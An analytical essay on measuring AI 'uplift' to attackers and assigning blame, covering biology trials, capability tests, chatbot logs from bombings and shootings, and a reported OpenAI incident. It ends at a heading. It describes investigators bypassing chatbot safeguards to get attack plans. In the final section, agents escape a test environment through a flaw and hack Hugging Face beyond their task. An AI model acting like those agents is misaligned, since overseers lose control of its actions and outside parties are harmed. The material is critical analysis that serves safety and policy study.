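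The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). By the formula above, the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points.

Too few people in either group succeeded to rule out that AI helped. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without AI, and with AI multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

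The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the gap is real and Tian and Pearl's assumptions hold, AI accounts for about one in five of the AI group's successes. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers broke four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When the researchers combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

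The models' mistakes caused some of the trouble. In the DNA assembly task, they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but got them right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

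The participants may also have used the AI badly. Forty per cent of those who had it never uploaded a picture. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, lists this as a known problem, because people may not realise that a chatbot can analyse photographs of their experiments. A practised user might have gained more. But the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

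The age of the models is a bigger limitation. For most of the trial, participants had Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. The trial is therefore decent evidence of what a beginner could have done with AI in mid-2025, but poor evidence of what a beginner could do today. The researchers also caution against using it to estimate the worst case.

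Novices did far better with AI when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Scores from experts who had only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often scored higher on their own than with a novice's help, so many of the novices weren't making full use of them.

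The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between their results doesn't have a single explanation. But it fits the case of the Yemeni rocket, where the software was easier to get than a working weapon. Laboratory work also takes both knowledge and manual skill, and a video may teach the manual skill better than text.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether uplift studies should look for a yes-or-no result, and recommends describing how AI changes what people do. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step breakdown shows why this is useful, since their main measure alone would have missed the progress people made before they failed. Still, a description cannot provide an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed.

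### "Already publicly available on the internet"

In January 2025 a man who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said the chatbot had given him "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

Readers could easily conclude from OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had made no difference, though OpenAI did not say so. People often argue that AI made no difference to an attack because the information it gave was already public, but that conclusion depends on several other premises too.

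Even that first premise often covers only part of what AI supplied. The habits of small firms may be described online, but somebody has to write the letter to a particular bakery. An agent that carries out an attack also does more than pass on information. JadePuffer's techniques were old and well known, but a person or a program still had to apply them.

The argument also assumes the attacker would have found the information in time. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt this. It argues that what protects many people from being tracked down is "not secrecy so much as cost", because the clues are public or cheap to buy, but someone has to read them.

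In one of its tests, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical set of posts ran to about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were artificial, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy on real ones, but the difference in speed is plausible. A patient stalker with one victim could manage without AI, but reading the posts of a thousand potential victims would take a person more than a year of full-time work. The model would need about eight days, or less with several copies running at once.

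Next, the attacker has to tell good information from bad. The internet is full of instructions that don't work, and a chatbot that catches a mistake can save an attacker from a failed attempt. But chatbots make mistakes too, as Hong and colleagues' participants discovered. Beginners most need their errors corrected and are least able to notice when a correction is wrong. The evidence on this premise is mixed, and AI could even leave an attacker worse off.

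Public instructions also have to fit the attacker's situation. A manual covers the usual case, while a chatbot can answer questions about one company's unusual network. Even if every relevant manual is public, none explains how to combine them to attack that company. Anthropic argues that obscurity no longer protects unusual systems, because AI lets attackers quickly understand and adapt to them.

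Finally, the attacker has to keep going when the work is difficult. A chatbot may help with this, since it will answer the fortieth question as readily as the first. The trial offers some support for this, because more of the people with AI started the tasks and they generally got further. But they reported about as much frustration and effort as the others, so AI may have made the early steps easier without making people much more determined.

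If an attacker asked a chatbot for a simple fact that was at the top of the search results, AI made almost no difference to whether he learned it. The chatbot was still a contributing cause if he used its answer, just as it would be if a swindler used a chatbot's answer after his accountant had told him the same thing.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends that people who handle dangerous biological findings consider how much new information would help both good and bad actors. Although the paper is not about chatbots, that is a better question to ask about a chatbot's answer than whether someone had already published the information.

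### Testing a model without an attacker

Anthropic's September 2026 tests also covered conventional weapons. Five models, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, wrote flight software for small drones in a computer simulation. In one test the software had to steer a drone into a vehicle, and each model had 12 launches to improve its code.

Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of launches, Kimi K3's on 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's on 5 per cent. When the car was moving at road speed, Opus 5's rate fell to 47 per cent and Sonnet 5's to zero. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Across all nine versions of the test, Opus 5 hit on 20 per cent of its 540 launches. A headline writer could accurately report a hit rate of 80 per cent, 20 per cent or close to zero, depending on which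 versions of the test the headline covered.

None of these figures measures uplift, and Anthropic says "we do not measure uplift directly". The test gives roughly the chance of success with AI, for the software alone. Calculating uplift also requires the chance of success without AI, which is missing because no human engineers attempted the task without it. A model that hits four times out of five could add a great deal to a team with no good engineer but nothing to a team that already has one.

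Anthropic did compare models with people on a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Half of Claude Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 kilometres of the right place, against 151 kilometres for the top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images. But the players had different pictures and could look around the scene, so the comparison is only rough.

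Anthropic calls the drone results a lower bound on what the models can do, because they had no internet access and no human to point out their mistakes. That seems right for writing software in the simulation. It is less clear for a real weapon, because the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones and, as the company acknowledges, nothing replaces tests with real hardware.

The tests are better at showing change. If next year's models can hit the camouflaged car, a relevant ability has improved, even if nobody can say how much this raises a real group's chances of success.

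### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift in its threat reports as how much more harm happened with AI than would have happened without it, and looks at an attack's speed, scale and depth. Depth seems to mean how far attackers get into a victim's systems and how much expertise they can draw on.

This definition includes effects that the chance of success leaves out. If AI lets a gang send 1,000 invoices instead of 100, and one in ten still works, the gang gets 100 payments instead of ten. The uplift per invoice is zero, but ten times as many firms lose money.

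Anthropic applied the definition to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The company thinks campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

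The three hours and the 1.8 million apps describe what happened with AI. Readers have only the judgement of Anthropic's investigators on what would have happened without it. The investigators know the field well, so their judgement carries some weight, but it should be treated with care. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and Anthropic says criminals were searching the internet for ways in long before AI. The search through the apps used ten rented servers and TruffleHog, an ordinary program for finding passwords in code, so some of that scale would have been possible without any AI model.

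### From many attackers to one attack

Wright and Puppe distinguish general causation (whether one kind of thing can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it did so on a particular occasion). Trials and capability tests mostly provide evidence about general causation. A case study examines one occasion but has nothing to compare it with.

| Evidence | What it can establish about one attack | What it leaves open |
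|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | How often AI makes the difference for similar people, tasks and models | Whether this attacker was one of the people for whom it did |
| Capability test | That the model could have done the work | Whether it did the work, and whether the attacker needed it to |
| Case study | What the attacker asked for, received and used | What the attacker would have done without it |

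The word "similar" in the first row rules out many cases. Hong and colleagues studied beginners using mid-2025 models, so we can infer very little from their results about the Yemeni cell, which already had expertise and hardware. A capability test is most useful for rebutting the claim that AI could not have done what a threat report describes, because one success disproves it.

An investigator can combine totals with evidence from the individual case. Suppose a detective knows only that a particular one of the 100 swindlers used AI and got paid. Based on the totals, the chance that this fraud needed AI is at least one in six. If the swindler's messages to the chatbot then show that he had finished the letter before he opened it and changed only a comma afterwards, the chance falls to almost nothing. If instead the bookkeeper who paid had ignored three letters the swindler wrote himself,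 and paid a day after receiving the one AI wrote, the chance rises well above one in six. The detective still couldn't be certain, because a fourth letter written by the swindler might have worked too.

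## What chat logs show in bombings and shootings

After a bombing or a shooting, police can sometimes read the attacker's messages to a chatbot, as the detective in the last example could read the swindler's. These attacks are simpler than the hacking cases in one respect, because a person drove the car or fired the gun and nobody has to work out whether an AI agent did it. It is still uncertain how much the chatbot's answers contributed.

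### The Cybertruck in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver shot himself just before the explosion and was the only person to die. Seven others had minor injuries. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, logs from the investigation showed that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police.

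He was also an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier, so he probably knew more about weapons and explosives than most people who ask such questions. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information, along with warnings.

The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer". If he meant that detectives would now have to look for chatbot conversations as well as web searches, he was right. Applied to the attack itself, the phrase implies that AI helped the attacker a great deal. A chat log can't establish that, because it doesn't show what a trained soldier could have done with a search engine. ASIS lists the case among "mass casualty events" that chatbots have helped to bring about, which is an overstatement because only the driver died.

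Earlier the same day, a man inspired by Islamic State attacked New Year crowds in New Orleans. He had scouted the area with smart glasses, according to the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke. He used the glasses to gather information, much as he might have used a chatbot, but it would be odd to say that the glasses planned the attack.

### The shooting at Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old student, whose trial is due to start in June 2027. According to court documents, he used ChatGPT extensively in the hours before the attack, asking, among other things, what media coverage a mass shooting would likely get and when the student union was busiest.

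The gunman's two guns came from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, and he could not have carried out the shooting without a gun. ChatGPT's contribution is much harder to establish. He waited in a parking garage for most of an hour and opened fire just before noon. This timing is consistent with ChatGPT telling him that the building filled up at lunchtime, but a student at the university could have known that already.

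Descriptions of the chatbot's part vary. A news article on the website of the US House Homeland Security Committee says the suspect "allegedly" discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen "used A.I. to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada". "Discussed plans" suggests that the suspect discussed the attack itself with ChatGPT, which neither of the two questions above required. "Used A.I. to plan" is defensible, since choosing a time is part of planning, but some readers will picture a chatbot planning the whole attack.

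The committee's article also quotes Representative August Pfluger, who says AI is supposed to have guardrails against questions such as "How would you terrorize a school?" A filter could catch that question far more easily than one about when the student union is busiest, which a student collecting signatures for a petition might also ask.

### The Red Fort bombing in Delhi

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing 15 people, including the bomber. Investigators traced the car to a doctor who worked at a university in Faridabad, a nearby city. They allege that he belonged to a network of doctors with handlers abroad. That day and the day before, police had searched two houses in Faridabad and found more than 2,900 kilograms of explosives, along with chemicals, electronic parts and rifles.

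If the allegations are right, the bomber had accomplices, a scientific education, a very large stock of material and people abroad he could ask for advice. Investigators also suspect that he panicked after the police raids and set the bomb off early or mishandled it. If so, the raids explain the time and place of the car explosion better than any chatbot does.

The claim about ChatGPT comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorists' activity online. McElroy (2026) reported it for The National in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. The article's summary line is fairly precise, and describes an al-Qaeda-aligned cell that used ChatGPT "to research bomb-making". The caption under the photograph makes the stronger claim that the attack "was found to have received AI assistance". The cell could have used ChatGPT for research without receiving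 any assistance, for example if ChatGPT had refused every question.

### What a log can prove

A complete log shows what someone typed, when, and how the chatbot replied, so it can settle disputes about timing and provide strong evidence of intent. A 16-year-old in Finland researched his attack with ChatGPT for nearly four months before stabbing three classmates in May 2025, according to court records cited in SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. It would be hard to argue that he acted on impulse after four months of such questions.

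But a chat log shows only part of a person's state of mind. The Finnish court convicted the boy of three attempted murders but found him not criminally responsible because of his mental state, and ordered psychiatric treatment instead of prison.

Innocent questions can also look sinister in hindsight. Suppose 5,000 people ask a chatbot in one year when a student union is busiest, and one of them later attacks it. The question looks like reconnaissance to a detective who reads only the attacker's log. But 4,999 harmless people asked it too, so on its own it is weak evidence of planning. Together with the question about media coverage of mass shootings, it is stronger evidence, because far fewer people would ask both.

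| Claim | What the log contributes | What investigators need besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker asked a chatbot for help | The question and its time | Proof of who was using the account |
| The attacker used the answer | The answer | Signs of that answer in the attack |
| The attack needed the answer | Sometimes a hint of what the attacker already knew | The attacker's training, accomplices, searches and other sources |

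An unusual mistake is the best sign that an attacker used a chatbot's answer. For example, if a chatbot gives the wrong name for a bakery's street and a swindler's invoice has the same wrong name, the swindler almost certainly copied it. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because he could have found the right name anywhere. The answer "lunchtime" in the Florida case is weaker evidence for the same reason.

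Chat logs are least useful for showing whether an attacker needed the chatbot, because people rarely tell it what they would do if it refused. An investigator might find that the attacker had got the same answer from a search engine ten minutes earlier, which would suggest that the chatbot was less important. Or the log might show that he was stuck on one problem for weeks until a reply solved it. Neither finding would be conclusive, but either would be better evidence than the fact that he used a chatbot, which is often all that police announce.

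Police can be careful in their announcements. In August 2026, when Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, they said he "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning". With this wording, they claimed very little that they might later have to retract.

### How common it is, and how much it has helped

The fullest review of such cases in Western countries is *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. Thomas Renard and two colleagues identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. They analysed 12 plots in detail, focusing on attack preparations rather than the much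 more common use of AI for propaganda.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from July, gives a higher count of more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", involving at least 11 different AI tools. The count is higher partly because Tech Against Terrorism's tracker also includes mass violence without a terrorist motive and isn't confined to two continents.

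Both figures are probably too low. Prosecutions lag months or years behind the conduct and include only cases that led to a charge, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism's longer account of its work, published in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Investigators can also miss chatbot use if they don't look for it.

However, counting cases doesn't measure how much AI helped. ICCT chose plots in which a chatbot had played some part, so its collection can show what attackers ask for but has no similar plots without a chatbot for comparison. In the press release, the cases are "linked to more than 70 deaths", which a hurried reader could take as the number of people AI has killed. If the tracker includes Delhi, as seems likely, up to 15 of those deaths come from a bombing by a cell that allegedly had tonnes of explosives.

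Researchers who have looked for a large effect have mostly not found one. When few cases were public, GNET judged that none seemed to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in the West Point journal in May 2026, concludes that chatbots make research on targets more efficient but have not enabled new kinds of planning. Terrorists could already scout a site from a laptop, and a chatbot's invented facts may cause them trouble. Broekaert and Clarke likewise expect AI to increase the threat from attack planning only moderately, though they warn that small gains can add up.

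The best evidence on the other side comes from Nigeria rather than from chat logs. Antonia Juelich, a researcher with a Cambridge University programme on AI policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. *The Handler Was the App*, by dexteringram, retells one account from her study, in which a member asked a chatbot how to get motorbikes across the defences around a military base. Mechanics altered the bikes, the riders practised on obstacles they had built, and the group took the base.

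Unlike most of the Western cases, this account describes people acting on the chatbot's answer. But former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and an interviewer can't check a conversation recounted from memory. The account also doesn't show that the group needed a chatbot, because mechanics and riders who were willing to practise until they stopped falling might have found a method without one. Still, Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, argues that Boko Haram has made AI part of both combat and daily operations. If she is right, GNET's judgement may be out of date for organised groups, even if it remains fair for lone attackers in Europe and North America.

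The press was less cautious. The day after Juelich's study came out, Sood (2026) published *AI has already fallen into the wrong hands*, whose headline continues "and they're using it to make bombs". The summary below the headline says only that terrorist groups have "reportedly" misused AI tools.

### Tests that produce attack plans

Since investigators can't rerun an attack without the chatbot, some organisations test what chatbots will provide. On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, released the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the platforms produced information for a bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four at first refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but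 GAO's investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques.

According to ABC News, GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, to check whether the plans were feasible. Investigators had randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios and tested each platform once. One run can show that a platform can produce such a plan, but not how often an ordinary user would get one.

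*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) makes AI the subject of its headline. This has some justification. The investigators chose the kind of attack, but the platforms suggested targets, dates and methods, and choosing a target is part of what *direction* means. However, the headline leaves out how hard the investigators had to push the platforms.

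GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but stresses that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That speed could matter a great deal, because police and relatives have more time to notice a plot that takes months. But "weeks or months" is only an estimate of the time needed without AI, and the Finnish boy took nearly four months even with a chatbot.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to compare the help AI models give with what an attacker could find through an ordinary web search. It put nearly 2,500 single questions to 27 models, then had software run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. It found that around a third of the models' answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what the searches provided. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave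 at least one answer that went beyond public sources.

That seriously challenges the argument that everything a chatbot says is on the internet anyway. However, *Guardrails Under Test* uses "uplift" for the gap between a model's answer and what public sources would provide, and the biology trial with novices showed that a better answer does not always lead to a better result. The average also covers a mix of 27 models. Only four were closed, meaning that people can reach them only through the developer's own service, and two of the others were versions without their safety training. The average is therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT, the chatbot in all three attacks above, would have replied.

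A newer test by the same organisation covered more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". This standard makes sense for a safety test because one answer may be all an attacker wants. But a model could refuse hundreds of requests and still fail, so the result doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists.

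None of these tests can show that an earlier attack depended on a chatbot, even if GAO is right about the danger. GAO tested the platforms in the spring of 2026, more than a year after the Las Vegas explosion, and companies change their models often. Its investigators also kept going until they had a full plan, whereas the suspect in the Tallahassee, Florida, attack that killed two people reportedly asked about media coverage and busy times.

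AI companies sometimes go too far in discounting tests of their chatbots. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that eight of ten chatbots had helped testers who posed as teenagers planning violence, OpenAI objected that the testers had used "adversarial tactics" to get past its safeguards, SOFX reports. That is a good reason not to treat the results as typical conversations, but they still matter because real attackers can use such tactics too.

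### Did the chatbot encourage the attacker?

Some chatbots are accused of encouraging attackers rather than giving them information. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. The concern is that Sarai made him more willing to act.

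To judge whether a chatbot influenced an attacker, investigators need its replies more than his questions, and they need to know what he wanted before the conversations began. Suppose one man buys a weapon, writes a farewell letter and then tells a chatbot, which calls him brave. Another complains about his neighbours for weeks and first mentions violence after the chatbot suggests it. The second log is much stronger evidence of influence, although the first chatbot's reply may be just as appalling. A few quoted lines can mislead in either direction, since one encouraging reply may be among 50 that urged the attacker to get help.

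In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study, only Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, actively encouraged violence, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. In one exchange, it suggested that a user who had expressed anger physically harm bullies. That is good evidence that the product is dangerous, but it can't show that any particular attacker received such a reply or was influenced by one.

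Some doubt that chatbots radicalise many people. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* describes becoming a terrorist as a messy social process in which technology can play a part but is "rarely causative". In an earlier article, GNET questioned the evidence for a widely reported warning that chatbots would draw people into terrorism. The warning came from the official who reviews Britain's terrorism laws.

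*Guardrails Under Test* argues that a long conversation may influence an attacker through many small nudges, whereas sceptics look for one decisive message. A chatbot might settle a doubt, correct a misunderstanding, or treat the plan as serious. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, sees a precedent in the "virtual planners" who used to coach attackers over social media from conflict zones. In Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, he says some lone attackers now turn to AI for that support, though he doesn't think it has replaced humans.

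The idea of many small nudges is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any long conversation contains something that could count as one. Investigators would do better to look for a change in the attacker's behavior, such as buying a weapon soon after a particular exchange. They should also read the conversations in which the chatbot gave no dangerous information, because a chatbot can refuse every question about weapons and still tell a lonely man that his plan is good.

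## Who is responsible when AI is named as the cause

If investigators prove that a chatbot's reply helped push a lonely man into violence, they still have to decide who is responsible. It could be the man, the company that built the chatbot, or somebody who saw the plan and did nothing. Headlines that name AI as the cause, or mention only the man, leave out this question.

### Causes, blame and liability

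*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, as even a storm can. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or credit, which usually requires some control over events and some chance of foreseeing the outcome. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, means having to answer for the outcome under the law, for instance by paying compensation.

Suppose a mill owner tells an AI agent only to bring in cash, and the agent bills a bakery for flour that never arrives. The agent caused the false bill, but the owner deserves some blame for giving such a vague order and not checking the results. Even if the owner had been careful, a court would probably make the mill return the money, because the mill has no right to keep it. The bakery can't sue the agent, since the law doesn't treat software as a person who can owe money. Naming the AI as the cause may be accurate, but it doesn't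 help the bakery work out whom to ask for a refund.

Some philosophers worry about *responsibility gaps*, cases where a machine causes harm and nobody deserves blame because nobody could have predicted or controlled what it did. Such gaps may exist, but anyone who claims to have found one needs to show that the people involved couldn't have known better, not just that a machine acted last.

### When another person's choice breaks the chain

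The causes of any harm go back indefinitely, so judges need somewhere to stop. One traditional stopping point is another person's free, deliberate and informed act. Lawyers call this an *intervening act* and say it breaks the chain of causation. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs somebody with it, courts normally hold the buyer responsible, not the shop, even if the buyer could not have got a knife anywhere else.

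A deliberate crime does not always break the legal chain of causation between another person's earlier carelessness and the harm. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court made the decorator pay because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. American courts have a similar rule for cases where the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk that someone else would commit a crime.

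An AI company whose chatbot helped a swindler could argue that the swindler's choice broke the chain of causation. The victim could reply that the company knew about this kind of fraud and had built filters against it, so it was more like the decorator than the knife shop. That reply is strong because companies that publish threat reports can hardly say that misuse surprised them. The victim would still have to prove that the company was careless and that the chatbot made a difference. It would be hard to call a company careless because its chatbot answered a question about when a student union is busiest.

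If no person chose the attack, nobody's deliberate act can break the causal chain between the company that ran the model and the harm. The model acted last, but that should no more protect the company than a dog's bite protects its owner. Headlines that blame AI can obscure this, because readers may come to see the model as a separate wrongdoer.

### Who escapes blame

Critics of the phrase "AI did it" often worry that it excuses the humans who made the decisions. An official who says the system chose the target sounds less guilty than one who admits approving it.

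Others worry instead that stressing the human user excuses the developer. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied what happened after the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database and found that companies often blamed users or third parties when journalists or regulators questioned them. After a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made many more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-written articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them.

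Both worries are justified. Two people can each deserve serious blame for the same harm, though people sometimes argue as if there were a fixed amount of blame to share out. The decorator left the door unlocked, but that did not make the thief any less guilty. Courts sometimes divide compensation into percentages, but they do so to decide how much each party pays.

Emphasizing human responsibility can also lead to blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person near an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

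In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But a later study of the crash, which Richards and colleagues cite, identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, and she could have controlled very few of them.

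People do not always blame the nearest human. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to provide a system it admitted was unfinished. Richards and colleagues found that crashes into emergency vehicles led to more demands for Tesla to be held accountable than we would expect from Elish's idea.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. An American strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon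 had not released its own findings by 26 November.

Newsweek's headline presents AI as the traitor, but all three reported failures involve people. Somebody left old information in use, and somebody received a warning and did not act on it. The third, "over-reliance on AI", also describes what people did with a system, although its design may have encouraged them. For example, mistakes are more likely when a screen shows a target without showing how old the information about it is.

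Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Both companies have an interest in these answers, and outsiders can't check them without the Pentagon's findings.

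Amodei's point about the final decision may well be correct, but it could put the officer who approved the strike in a moral crumple zone. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on the school. An officer who had hours and ignored a clear warning would bear much of the blame personally. If the officer had a minute and saw only old information, more of the blame belongs to the commanders who set the pace and to whoever failed to update the records.

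The people who plan and approve an attack, not the AI they use, are responsible for it. The laws of war require them to take feasible precautions to check their targets, and using a faster targeting system does not remove that duty.

### The ship that nobody boarded

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), four anonymous sources told CNN that an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had wrongly described the ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had misidentified the cargo.

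Several headlines leave out the analyst. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) continues with the quotation "Almost started a war". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) also makes an "AI error" the subject, though the article's first sentence describes a report "produced with the help of" AI. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) attributes the whole error to AI in its headline, while the article's summary calls the report "AI-assisted".

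"AI-assisted" could mean that a model invented the cargo and the analyst believed it, or that the analyst made the mistake and a model polished the wording. In the first case, "AI error" would reasonably describe where the mistake began, but not how it started a military operation, because the analyst accepted the model's answer and officers then began preparing to intercept the ship.

Blaming only the analyst would also be a mistake, because the intelligence service decides which tools its analysts use, how much time they get and who checks their work. If a single misreading can send forces towards a foreign ship, the service's checks are also at fault.

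"Almost started a war" goes further than the evidence. Mehta reports that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. The checks therefore worked, although very late, and nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. An editor could have written "US nearly boarded Chinese ship after analyst using AI misidentified cargo", which is hardly longer than the headlines above and names both the person and the tool.

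### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In both military cases a person approved the operation. No person chose Hugging Face as a target in July 2026.

OpenAI (2026) first reported on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to find answers to a test of how well they could hack. It had deliberately reduced their usual safeguards for the test. In a fuller account five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what their developers intended, and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

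The August account also contains much evidence against OpenAI. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks drove much of the incident. The company had tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning but did not run them on this test. It says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who later handled a related security problem did not understand how serious it was.

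OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its models would attack Hugging Face in particular, but it already had evidence that they were getting out of their test environment, so it is hard to describe the incident as a responsibility gap.

People who see a human failure are partly right. OpenAI had closed off direct internet access, but the models got around this through a previously unknown flaw. Klonick, who accused OpenAI of presenting its failure as a feat, concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open." That was a reasonable suspicion in July, but it isn't quite accurate. OpenAI was more like a guard who locks the door, then switches off the alarm and overlooks a report of somebody trying the windows.

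The models' conduct mattered too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Others declined, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. OpenAI had given them all the same kind of test, so the test alone can't explain why only some took part.

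The set-up still made a very large difference. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, wrote that the models "autonomously decided to hack another company". That fairly describes who picked the target, but it omits that OpenAI had set them a hacking test and weakened their safeguards.

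### How Anthropic changed its explanation

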